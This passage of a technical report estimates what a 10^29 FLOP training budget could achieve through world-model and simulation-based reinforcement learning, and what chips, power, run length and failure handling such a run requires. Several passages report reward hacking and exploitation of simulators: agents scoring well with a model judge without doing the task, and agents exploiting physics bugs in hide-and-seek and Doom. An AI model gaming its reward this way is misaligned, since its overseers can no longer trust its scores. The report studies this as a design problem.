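Dreamer 4, published later that year, never played the real game in training. Its world model learned from about 2,500 hours of human play, and the agent then practised inside the model. Finding a diamond takes over 20,000 actions in the right order, and the agent did it in 0.7% of its hour-long attempts at the real game. That rate is low, but it is enough to show that skills can carry over from a learned simulator to the game it imitates.

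Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a more general world model. It turns a written description into a scene, rendered at 24 frames a second, that a person or agent can move around in (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). It generates each frame from the preceding frames and the latest action.

Google DeepMind used Genie 3 to train SIMA 2, an agent built on a small version of the language model Gemini. The agent takes images of the game as input and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that most of the agent's game data came from people playing, and that it was then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In the ten games and research worlds it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced players.

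SIMA 2 can also improve without further human play. In ASKA, a Viking survival game kept out of its earlier training, one copy of Gemini set tasks while another watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. It first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually passed them all, with a higher average score than experienced players. But Gemini scored both the training and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini scores highly. A separate test is more convincing. Following a person's instructions, an agent trained this way built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 did without the extra practice.

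The team repeated the method in city scenes generated by Genie 3, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Scores often rose by 25 points or more. The agent also improved on most tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. These tasks mainly involved finding the way to something, and Gemini again scored the results.

### The argument for experience

Sutton and AlphaGo's David Silver make the fullest case for this route in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They begin by claiming that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. For text this is roughly right at the scale of the reference budget, although a larger model could make up for most of the shortfall.

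They also argue that a model can learn only so much from human knowledge. No text contains a theorem that nobody has discovered, and a person who rates an idea before anyone has tried it may reject a good one. Fortune (2026) gives the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which the expert commentators took for a mistake. But AlphaGo had begun by copying human games before it improved through self-play, so the move shows only that reinforcement learning can take a system beyond the human knowledge it started from. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, is better evidence for leaving human data out, at least in Go.

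The next premise is that experience doesn't run out, because a stronger agent gets into new situations and so produces new data. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This supports the premise, but AlphaProof too began with human examples.

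An agent also needs a measure of how well it is doing, and Silver and Sutton expect this to come from measurements of the world, such as costs, exam results, heart rates or carbon dioxide levels. A user would state a goal such as getting fitter, and a second network would choose which measurements to reward. The user's satisfaction would gradually correct that choice. They also cite an argument that a single reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, since even a simple goal can require many skills in a complicated world.

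Their last premise, that current technology with suitable algorithms is already powerful enough, has the least support. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing agents never moved from simulators with clear scores to open-ended reality. They think this is about to change because agents can now use computers and reinforcement learning works on a wider range of reasoning problems.

Even if every premise is true, the argument supports agents that spend months or years learning from the real world. To spend 10^29 FLOP on simulated experience in 270 days, a developer must also believe that skills learned in simulators carry over to reality.

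### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on this. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Three of the six new "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that in June the company, which still had no product, chose Google Cloud to supply it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

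Silver wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Sequoia Capital, one of his investors, calls the planned system a "superlearner" and says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company does no pretraining and uses no human data. The agents will learn to achieve goals and work together in simulations, but in an interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver was "cagey" about what the simulations will look like.

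In the same interview, Silver said that a system trained on the beliefs of people who thought the earth was flat would keep making that mistake, even if it could improve its own code, unless it could interact with the real world. A learner trained only in simulation has a similar problem. Sequoia imagines a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles, but in a simulator it can find only the laws that programmers wrote or that a world model learned from its training data.

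Using a world model also makes it harder to avoid human data. Models like Genie learn from video, much of which shows places that people chose to film or games that people designed. A developer who wants to exclude this data has to write the simulator by hand or generate it with a program, as in XLand, and such worlds have so far been much simpler. The difficulty is mostly absent in mathematics and programming. A proof checker, for example, applies the actual rules of logic, so whatever an agent proves with it is also true outside the simulation.

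### The objection from Oak Lab

Sutton is taking a very different approach from Silver's at Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast interview, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation and need constant updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" and instead want a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts and never stops learning from the world.

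If they are right, the reference budget is the wrong size for a general learner. Suppose such a mind updates all its parameters ten times a second in real time:

6 × 10^12 parameters × 10 updates/s × 2.3 × 10^7 s ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The budget would be enough to run about 70 million of these minds for 270 days. To turn this into one run, the developer would need a way for millions of separate learners to pool what they have learned, and there is no proven method for doing that once the learners have diverged.

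Defenders of simulation can reply that a simulator doesn't have to match the world. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a controller in simulations with constantly changing friction, sizes and gravity. After about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the controller worked on a real hand, because reality was one more variation to adapt to. It solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones. This is evidence of transfer for only one skill, and OpenAI's engineers could list most of the physical properties that might differ between simulation and reality, whereas nobody could write such a list for running a business or treating a patient.

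### Why not start from text?

A developer could start with a language model and still train it in simulated worlds. SIMA's results favour this. Neither version had trained on Minecraft. SIMA 1, which had learned language only from notes on people's play, completed 2 of 50 kinds of task there, while SIMA 2, which is built on Gemini, completed 26. SIMA 2 also followed instructions in French, Mandarin and emojis, although all its game training was in English. But SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and other improvements, so Gemini may not account for the whole difference.

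Without game training, the small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the team's tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at only 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. A language model seems to learn a lot from text about what to do in these worlds but very little about how to move around in them.

Silver objects that human knowledge also brings human mistakes and habits, which might hold the learner back later. The main question is whether text gives the learner a head start or limits how good it can become. In Go, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games ended up stronger, though it also had a better network and search method. A head start also helps more in an open world, which lacks the early signal that self-play provides in Go. Nobody has published a comparison of learners with and without text at equal computation in a rich world. The Decoder notes that many researchers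 at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still think language models can achieve a great deal.

### What the budget buys

The sizing starts with the worlds. Suppose a world model has 10^10 parameters and describes each frame with 1,000 tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one simulated second costs

2 × 10^10 parameters × 24 frames × 1,000 tokens ≈ 5 × 10^14 FLOP

At that rate, 10^29 FLOP is enough for 2.1 × 10^14 seconds of simulated time, or about 6.6 million years. To generate that much within 270 days, with each world running in real time, the developer would need to run 9 million worlds in parallel.

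Parker-Holder and Fruchter give neither a parameter count nor the number of tokens per frame for Genie 3, so both are assumptions. Dreamer 4 offers a rough check. Its 2-billion-parameter world model runs at 21 frames a second on one H100 chip. If the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, the model uses 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is nearly as much as the figure above for Genie 3, though Dreamer 4's model is only a fifth of the size assumed for Genie 3, so the Genie 3 estimate may be too low.

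The learner then has to watch and learn from the video, at about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. If it's large and looks at everything, it costs far more than the world:

| Learner's parameters | What it reads per second | Simulated years on 10^29 FLOP, world included |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 4 frames of 256 tokens | 5.6 million |
| 10 billion | 24 frames of 1,000 tokens | 1.3 million |
| 1 trillion | 4 frames of 256 tokens | 370,000 |
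| 1 trillion | 24 frames of 1,000 tokens | 16,000 |

The 16,000 years in the last row is about a third of the 45,000 years that OpenAI Five spent on Dota 2 alone. So to acquire many skills on this budget, a trillion-parameter learner would have to process much less of each frame or learn much faster than earlier agents. Humans show that faster learning is possible, since they acquire many skills in a single childhood and 16,000 years is enough for about 900 childhoods.

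The calculation also leaves out several costs:

- Memory. Genie 3 can recall details from up to a minute earlier. A minute of video at this rate contains 1.4 million tokens. If the world model compared every new token with all of them, as a plain transformer does, a typical model of this size would use nearly 50 times more computation. The 6.6 million years would shrink to about 140,000. Developers have ways to look back more selectively, but they may lose some consistency.
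- Repeated passes. Many video models start each frame as noise and clean it up in several steps. Four steps would quadruple the cost.
- Training the world model. This is cheap by comparison. A million hours of video would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Judging the results. A judge with 10 billion parameters that looked at one frame a second would add about 4% to the cost of the world.

Handwritten simulators need far less compute per frame. At the rate assumed here, eight H100s could generate about 160 frames a second, compared with over a million for Megaverse on the same number of graphics chips. Dreamer's third version also avoids most of the computation by predicting short codes instead of full pictures. A developer could do most of the training in simple worlds and use the compute-heavy ones only for skills that depend on realistic detail. Compute would then be unlikely to run out first,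 and the developer would have more trouble deciding what the learner should do in all those worlds and making them different enough to be worth the time.

### What to reward

No single score can measure every task a general learner is meant to learn. SIMA 2 used Gemini to make up tasks and score the agent's attempts. The SIMA Team adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of attempts. This method works for any task a person can describe, but the agent may learn to get high scores without doing the task, just as language models do with their graders.

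Ineffable Intelligence can't use such a judge if it really excludes human data, because Gemini's judgement comes from human text. XLand's goals don't need one, because a program can check whether a cube is next to a pyramid, though not whether a story is funny or a plan is sensible. The measurements that Silver and Sutton want to use, such as exam results and heart rates, don't exist in a simulation unless someone builds a model of the student or the patient, and then the agent learns to do whatever scores well in that model.

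An agent can be rewarded for curiosity without a judge. In the simplest version, it earns a reward whenever it fails to predict what happens, so it seeks out what it doesn't yet understand. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel. The pictures came up at random, so the agent could never learn to predict them, and it explored the maze much more slowly. Later methods instead reward the agent for getting better at predicting, which removes the appeal of random pictures, but the agent can still make steady progress at predicting useless things.

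### Making the worlds different enough

The number of tasks is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. The Adaptive Agent's simulator can generate about 10^40 tasks, but all of them involve moving simple objects around a room. After a while, further practice only teaches an agent to handle new combinations of familiar things. The agent won't learn to read a map, bargain with a neighbour or repair an engine unless the worlds contain maps, neighbours and engines that behave realistically.

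Genie 3 offers much more visual variety, from volcanoes to ancient Athens, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter list the narrow range of actions an agent can take among its limitations. They also say it has difficulty modelling interactions between several characters and producing legible text, which matters because many important human skills depend on other people and on writing.

Other agents could supply some of the missing complexity, since each agent makes the world harder for the others as it learns. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), OpenAI had teams play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. OpenAI rewarded none of these steps individually. Progress stopped once the agents had exhausted the strategies that the boxes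 and ramps allowed.

In *Our Path to Superintelligence*, Oliver Cameron (2026) argues that the environment a brain grows up in has an outsized effect on how capable it can become, and that the field has put too little into dynamic worlds. Cameron runs Odyssey, a company that develops world models and would benefit if developers agreed, but the XLand results point in the same direction. Developers still lack a measure of variety that would let them predict whether a learner will gain anything new from the next million worlds, so they can only test it from time to time on kinds of world kept out of training.

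### When the simulator is wrong

A learner that trains in a flawed simulator will find and exploit the flaws. In the hide-and-seek experiment, hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall and out of the world, and seekers learned to "surf" on top of a box that should not have moved.

World models can be wrong in many more places, since nobody wrote their rules down. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured the effect of such errors in *World Models* (2018). Their agent learned to dodge fireballs entirely inside a model of the shooting game Doom, where it found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that acted at random. The researchers then made the model's predictions more random, so that no trick worked reliably. The agent now survived for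 about 900 steps in the model and about 1,100 in the game.

Adding randomness helped because Ha and Schmidhuber could test the agent in the real game and choose the best setting. A developer can also train several world models and penalise the agent for going where their predictions differ. Dreamer's cycle is more reliable because the agent regularly returns to the environment and collects new data in the places it was trying to exploit. All these methods need some access to the real environment, which is easy to arrange for Doom but expensive for a factory.

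Errors also accumulate, since each frame builds on the ones before. Genie 3's scenes stay consistent for a few minutes. Google DeepMind's newer page, *Create your own worlds*, advertises scenes that can handle "sustained interaction without degrading". On the 2025 figures, the reference budget would cover more than a trillion three-minute episodes, but the simulator couldn't produce one that lasted a day. A learner that left a half-built house in such a world and came back ten minutes later might find something else there, so it would have no reason to learn to plan ahead.

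### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

New training can interfere with old skills, as it does when one network learns several games. SIMA 2 lost some of Gemini's abilities this way. It scored 15% lower than the original model on a set of competition maths problems, 20% lower on difficult science questions and 8% lower on programming. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest and attributes their small size to the text and other general data it mixed with the game data. Other researchers have found that a model can lose its ability to hold a conversation when they train it on actions alone.

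Mixing in old data would work for a general learner too. Storing all the video for 6.6 million simulated years at two bytes per token would take about 10 exabytes. Storing one hundredth of it would take about 100 petabytes, which a developer of this size could manage. Forgetting is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for agents like Oak Lab's, which learn from each moment as it comes and run on very little hardware.

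Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two new kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy reached up to 89% on the early tasks but fell to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Over time, many of its units stopped responding to any input, and the others became too similar.

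Their remedy, continual backpropagation, tracks how useful each unit is and resets a small share of the least useful ones to random values. The network then kept learning well through thousands of tasks. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. But the published tests used small networks, and nobody has shown that resetting units works in a network with a trillion parameters, where the units rated least useful might hold rare but important knowledge. A run that mixes experience from millions of worlds in every batch should suffer less from the problem than one that visits them in sequence.

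### Robots run in real time

Robots would give the learner experience of the real world, with no simulator to exploit, but they can't run faster than real time. To match 6.6 million simulated years in 270 days, a developer would need about 9 million robots working day and night, nearly twice the number of industrial robots now in the world's factories.

Actual datasets are tiny by comparison. The start-up Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours (31 years) of people and machines handling objects, one of the largest datasets anyone had described. The company said it was adding 10,000 hours a week, which would add about 44 years over a 270-day run.

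That is too little to train a general learner, but it could be enough to correct a simulator. A developer can have robots attempt the tasks on which the simulated learner does suspiciously well, compare the results with the simulator's predictions, and retrain the world model where they differ. Each round takes as long as the robots need to attempt the tasks. Silver and Sutton suggest that the time real-world trials take may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

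### The cost of evolving a learner

Evolution produced general learners without anyone designing them, and Kokotajlo's Crystal Nights would have repeated the process in a virtual world. Cotra estimates that a faithful rerun would take 10^41 FLOP, a trillion times the reference budget. Evolving something as simple as a honeybee looks more feasible. A bee has about a million neurons with perhaps a billion connections. At ten operations per connection per second, a month-long life takes 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP, and the reference budget would cover a million bees for about 4 million generations.

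That calculation covers only the brains. If every bee needs its own view of a world that takes as much compute as the one estimated above, the world takes almost 50,000 times more compute than the bee, and the compute budget covers only 1,000 bees for about 80,000 generations. Those generations also have to run one after another. Fitting them into 270 days leaves less than five minutes for each month of life, so the world would have to run about 9,000 times faster than real time. Simple simulators might run that fast, but world models like Genie 3 are far too slow.

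Simple simulators bring back the problem of flaws, which evolution is good at finding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes simulated creatures selected for speed. The researchers expected them to evolve legs, but they grew into tall towers and fell over, because a falling tower moves fast.

An option that takes less compute is to search only for a better learning rule and let agents learn the skills themselves. Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025). They trained a population of agents in many environments and used the results to improve the rule by which all the agents updated their networks. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules on the standard set of Atari games and also worked well in games not used in the search.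 Oh now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable Intelligence, according to Kahn.

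## Chips, power, failures and time

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of its rated peak, an H100 can do this much in 270 days:

4 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 2.33 × 10^7 s ≈ 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^29 FLOP therefore needs about 11 million H100-equivalents, ten times the capacity of the largest data centre in the world. This is true for all four candidates, and the run needs more chips if they spend much of their time generating text.

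The assumed speed is realistic. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip on 16,384 H100s. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, which could in principle halve the number of chips. But Meta got only 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip when it pretrained a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in 8-bit arithmetic.

### Sites and supply

The site with the most computing capacity is in Memphis, Tennessee, and belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), it holds the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s and cost $35.8 billion. In 270 days, the whole site could perform 10^28 FLOP, ten times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The reference run would take seven years there. SpaceXAI currently shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software.

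The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. It projects that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, about a third of what the run needs. If capacity kept growing at the same rate from there, a single site could hold the 11 million needed in late 2028.

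Construction often runs late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put Colossus 2's capacity in 2026 at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a quarter more than the site had in August. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Nine months at that rate would cover two fifths of the reference budget, but Epoch AI now expects Microsoft to complete the site in the second quarter of 2028.

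Chip factories are less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's estimates for each type of chip add up to sales of 1.36 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2024. Epoch AI also reports that quarterly additions have since grown about 2.5-fold a year, which would bring the third quarter of 2026 to around 8.5 million. This extrapolation fits the one large component with a published figure for that quarter, the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 2 million for these. Four months of world output at the extrapolated rate would be enough for the run.

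No developer can buy four months of world output, though. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and at the same growth rate the total would have passed 40 million by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they still have that share, the reference run would need roughly all the capacity the three companies use.

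This could change quickly. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with the two or three leading developers each holding 15 to 20 million. His forecast of 18 million worldwide for the end of 2025 was slightly below what manufacturers had actually sold. If he is also right about 2027, one developer could have enough chips, but it would have to use more than half of them for a single run lasting nine months.

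Buying 11 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's cost would take about $345 billion. The run would cost around $35 billion at 2029 prices, because chips get cheaper and last for years. The developer therefore needs other work for the chips before and after the run.

### Power

Power use depends on the chip generation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the first Colossus at 300 MW for 200,000 H100-class chips, or 1.5 kW each. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling account for most of the difference.

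Colossus 2 uses newer Nvidia chips and has 946 MW for its computing hardware, excluding cooling, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a whole site's peak power by multiplying the hardware's power by 1.2 for the large cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. Hyperion's projected 1,632 MW for 3.7 million H100-equivalents implies 0.44 kW each, if both figures describe the same stage of construction.

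| Chips | Hardware power per H100-equivalent | Hardware power for the run | With cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, as in the first Colossus | – | – | 16 GW |
| Nvidia B200 and B300, as in Colossus 2 | 0.85 kW | 9.1 GW | 11 to 13 GW |
| Chips projected for Hyperion | 0.44 kW | 4.7 GW | 6 to 7 GW |

San Diego uses about 0.8 GW on average, so on current chips the run would need as much power as 14 to 16 such cities. The five largest data centres that Epoch AI expects companies to complete by 2028 will together have 9.1 GW for computing, exactly what the run needs on current chips, but they are for at least four developers. OpenAI comes closest to having enough, with Stargate New Mexico and a share of Fairwater Wisconsin. Those two sites will together have 4.0 GW, not far below what the run would need on the most efficient chips in the table.

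Pilz and colleagues expect power to limit growth before chips or money do. If the trends up to early 2025 continued, the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. Its peak would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and at 40% of that it could finish the reference run in under five months. Developers are making plans on this scale. Broadcom has arranged with two investment firms to enable more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. However, CRN reports completed financing for only the first $35 billion, which is for 1 GW.

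### Why the run can't simply last longer

A developer with sole use of Colossus 2 could start the reference run now and finish in seven years. By then, a competitor that had waited for better chips and methods would have overtaken it. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) turn this into an upper limit in *The longest training run*. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a date T, starts training at time S, and has to keep the chips and methods it starts with. If these improve at a combined rate g, the useful computation per dollar is proportional to

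e^(gS) × (T − S)

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length:

T − S = 1/g

Epoch AI has since updated the inputs. Each year, better methods make a given amount of computation three times as effective, and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. So g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 a year, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The reference run lasts 270 days, or 8.9 months.

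At these rates, a month's delay makes the remaining time about 12% more productive. That is a good trade in a 20-month run, where a month is 5% of the time, but a bad one in a four-month run. The same formula shows how much a developer loses by choosing another length:

| Length of run | Useful computation, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
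| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |
| 7 years | 0.1% |

Nine months is therefore not a sharp limit. A developer would lose only 6% by taking a year, but more than half by taking two.

The calculation assumes that progress is smooth, that the developer works towards a fixed date, and that it buys its chips instead of renting them. It also leaves out budget growth. If a developer can't add chips during a run, waiting brings a larger budget as well as better technology, and Sevilla and colleagues' original figures give a limit of 6.5 months. If it can add chips as its budget grows but can't change its methods, the same figures give a limit of 10.2 months.

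*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compares this model with 95 past runs and finds that developers don't behave as the model assumes. The average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date and cost about twice as much per operation as the best available. New chips come out every one or two years, so delaying a run by a month usually brings no better hardware. Developers can also use or rent out their chips after a run, which makes it less wasteful to buy them late. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which is still within the model's limit. In a later comment on the analysis, a researcher at Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the model's improvement against the disadvantages of releasing it late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

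The objections about chips make little difference to the result, because most of g comes from better methods. Without hardware progress, the best length would still be only 11 months. The assumption that methods stay fixed matters more, and it holds better for some candidates than for others. A developer can't easily change the design of a language model halfway through pretraining, whereas OpenAI changed OpenAI Five's network more than 20 times and kept training. Reinforcement learning runs might therefore be worth continuing for longer, which would help with month-long attempts.

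Frontier training runs are approaching the limit. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

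### Splitting one model across many chips

The 29-trillion-parameter language model is the hardest of the candidates to divide among chips. During training, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, for the parameter itself, its gradient and the running averages that guide the updates, so the model takes 460 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy fills about 6,000 chips, and the run could train around 1,800 copies side by side.

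Within a copy, the developer can divide the model in two ways. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's multiplications among several chips, which have to exchange partial results at every layer. This only works well over very fast links, such as those inside a server or rack. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few layers and passes the data from group to group. It moves much less data but leaves chips idle for part of every update. The later groups have nothing to do at the start, before the first data reach them. The earlier groups then have to wait in the middle, because the error is traced back from the last group to the first, and the later groups are idle again at the end. For each group, this comes to

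idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Here p is the number of groups in the pipeline, and m is the number of pieces into which the developer cuts the copy's share of the batch. With 16 groups, the chips are idle 48% of the time if there are 16 pieces and 10% of the time if there are 128, but each copy's share must contain enough data to be cut into 128 pieces.

The copies also have to combine their gradients after each update, a method called data parallelism. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients is 58 terabytes. With the usual method, every copy sends about twice that amount, or 19 gigabytes per chip. An H100's standard network connection carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes about 0.4 seconds. How much this matters depends on the size of the batch:

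| Tokens per update | Updates in the run | Computing time per update | Exchange time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5.8 million | 4 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 million | 58 million | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |

With the larger batch, the chips can exchange gradients while they compute and lose little time. With the smaller one, the exchange takes as long as the computing, so any delay leaves the chips waiting. Adding chips makes this worse because it shortens the computing time but not the exchange. A larger batch would give each chip more to compute, but it makes good use of the data only up to the critical batch size.

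Meta saw a mild form of this with Llama 3. When it doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, each chip's speed fell from 43% of its peak to 41%.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that, for a three-month run, moving data starts to slow the chips considerably above about 10^28 FLOP, and that a run of more than about 10^31 FLOP is impossible. Larger batches, or models with fewer but wider layers, would raise both limits. The reference run uses ten times as much compute as the lower limit, but it lasts three times as long, which leaves more time for each update. It looks feasible, though 40% of peak may be optimistic for a pretraining run of this size.

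### A failure every 17 seconds

Chips, cables and power supplies break, and any one failure can stop a run in which every chip waits for the others. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for OPT, a 2022 language model, which shows that the team couldn't train for more than one or two days at a time on 128 servers. At eight chips per server, that is one stop for every 1,000 to 2,000 chip-days. Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one for every 2,100 chip-days.

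| Run | Chips | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | about 1,000 | 1 to 2 days |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3 hours |
| Reference run on B200s | 4.3 million | 43 seconds |
| Reference run on H100s | 10.7 million | 17 seconds |

The last two rows assume that chips fail as often as Meta's did in the Llama 3 run. The hardware had become only slightly more reliable since OPT, but Meta still kept its chips doing useful work over 90% of the time, because software handled nearly all interruptions automatically.

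The standard protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything the run needs to continue. After a failure, all the chips return to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Saving too often wastes time, and so does saving too rarely. A well-known approximation for the best interval is

interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

If saving takes 30 seconds, a run like Llama 3's should save its progress about every 14 minutes. In the reference run, another failure would usually occur before a save finished. If a full restart took ten minutes, about 35 more parts would fail in that time, so the run would never resume.

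A run of this size therefore has to continue while parts of it are broken. It can do so because it trains 1,800 copies of the model, and when one stops, the others can carry on. A spare chip replaces the faulty one, and the stopped copy loads the current parameters from another copy and rejoins. On H100s, each copy would fail about every eight and a half hours. If recovery took ten minutes, around 35 copies would be missing at any moment, which is only 2% of the run's capacity. Google used a similar method for the first Gemini models in 2023, keeping spare copies of the model in memory, and reported that the share of time spent on useful work rose from 85% to 97%. No developer has reported results for anything close to 1,800 copies of a model this large.

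### Wrong answers from working chips

Some faulty chips keep running and return wrong numbers. Because the copies average their gradients, one bad value can reach every parameter in every copy within one update. The damage may be obvious, such as a sudden jump in the error, or it may be too small to notice until after days of further training. Going back to a checkpoint then helps only if the developer still has one from before the fault.

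Six of Llama 3's 419 interruptions came from such silent errors. At the same rate, the reference run would have about 70 a day on H100s, counting only the kind Meta detected. To find a faulty chip, a developer can repeat part of an update on different hardware and compare the results. This requires software that gives exactly the same answer each time, which is hard when thousands of chips add up numbers in whatever order they arrive. Testing the chips regularly also helps. If the tests and repeated calculations took 1% of the time, they would use the equivalent of 107,000 H100s, about half of the first Colossus.

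### Several sites at once

A developer that can't get 9 GW in one place can link several sites. Epoch AI says this is uncommon, but developers have done it with runs below frontier scale. For the 29-trillion-parameter model, suppose ten sites the size of Colossus 2 each add up their own gradients and then exchange the totals. Each site would have to send about 100 terabytes per update. To finish within the four seconds of computing, it would need to send around 200 terabits a second.

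Equipment for linking data centres exists. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom’s Growth into 2026 and Beyond* describes a Broadcom router chip, Jericho 4, that handles 51.2 terabits a second and can connect more than 200,000 machines across several data centres. Each site would need several of these chips and its own optical fibres, which would cost little compared with the $36 billion site. Distance is a minor problem, since light travels 1,000 km through fibre in five milliseconds.

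Sites can also exchange data less often. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method called DiLoCo, in which several groups of chips train separately for hundreds of updates and then average their changes. With eight groups, the model did as well as one trained in the usual way, while the groups exchanged 500 times less data. For the reference run, that would cut traffic between sites from 200 terabits a second to 0.4. The models tested had at most 400 million parameters. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes using a related method to train a model with 107 billion parameters, but relying on that method for a model 270 times larger would still be a considerable risk.

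### What each candidate needs

Pretraining needs few ordinary processors, because the text already exists and the chips only have to read it. It puts the most load on the links between the chips, because the model is large and is updated every few seconds.

Reinforcement learning on a language model needs more chips but much less bandwidth between sites. With eight-hour attempts, the trillion-parameter model gets about one update an hour. A site that only generates attempts downloads the new parameters, about a terabyte, and sends back what the model wrote. The 11 million attempts together produce 550 million tokens a second, or about 35 gigabits a second at eight bytes per token. That is thousands of times less than one site must send in pretraining. Slow attempts still delay the updates wherever the chips are.

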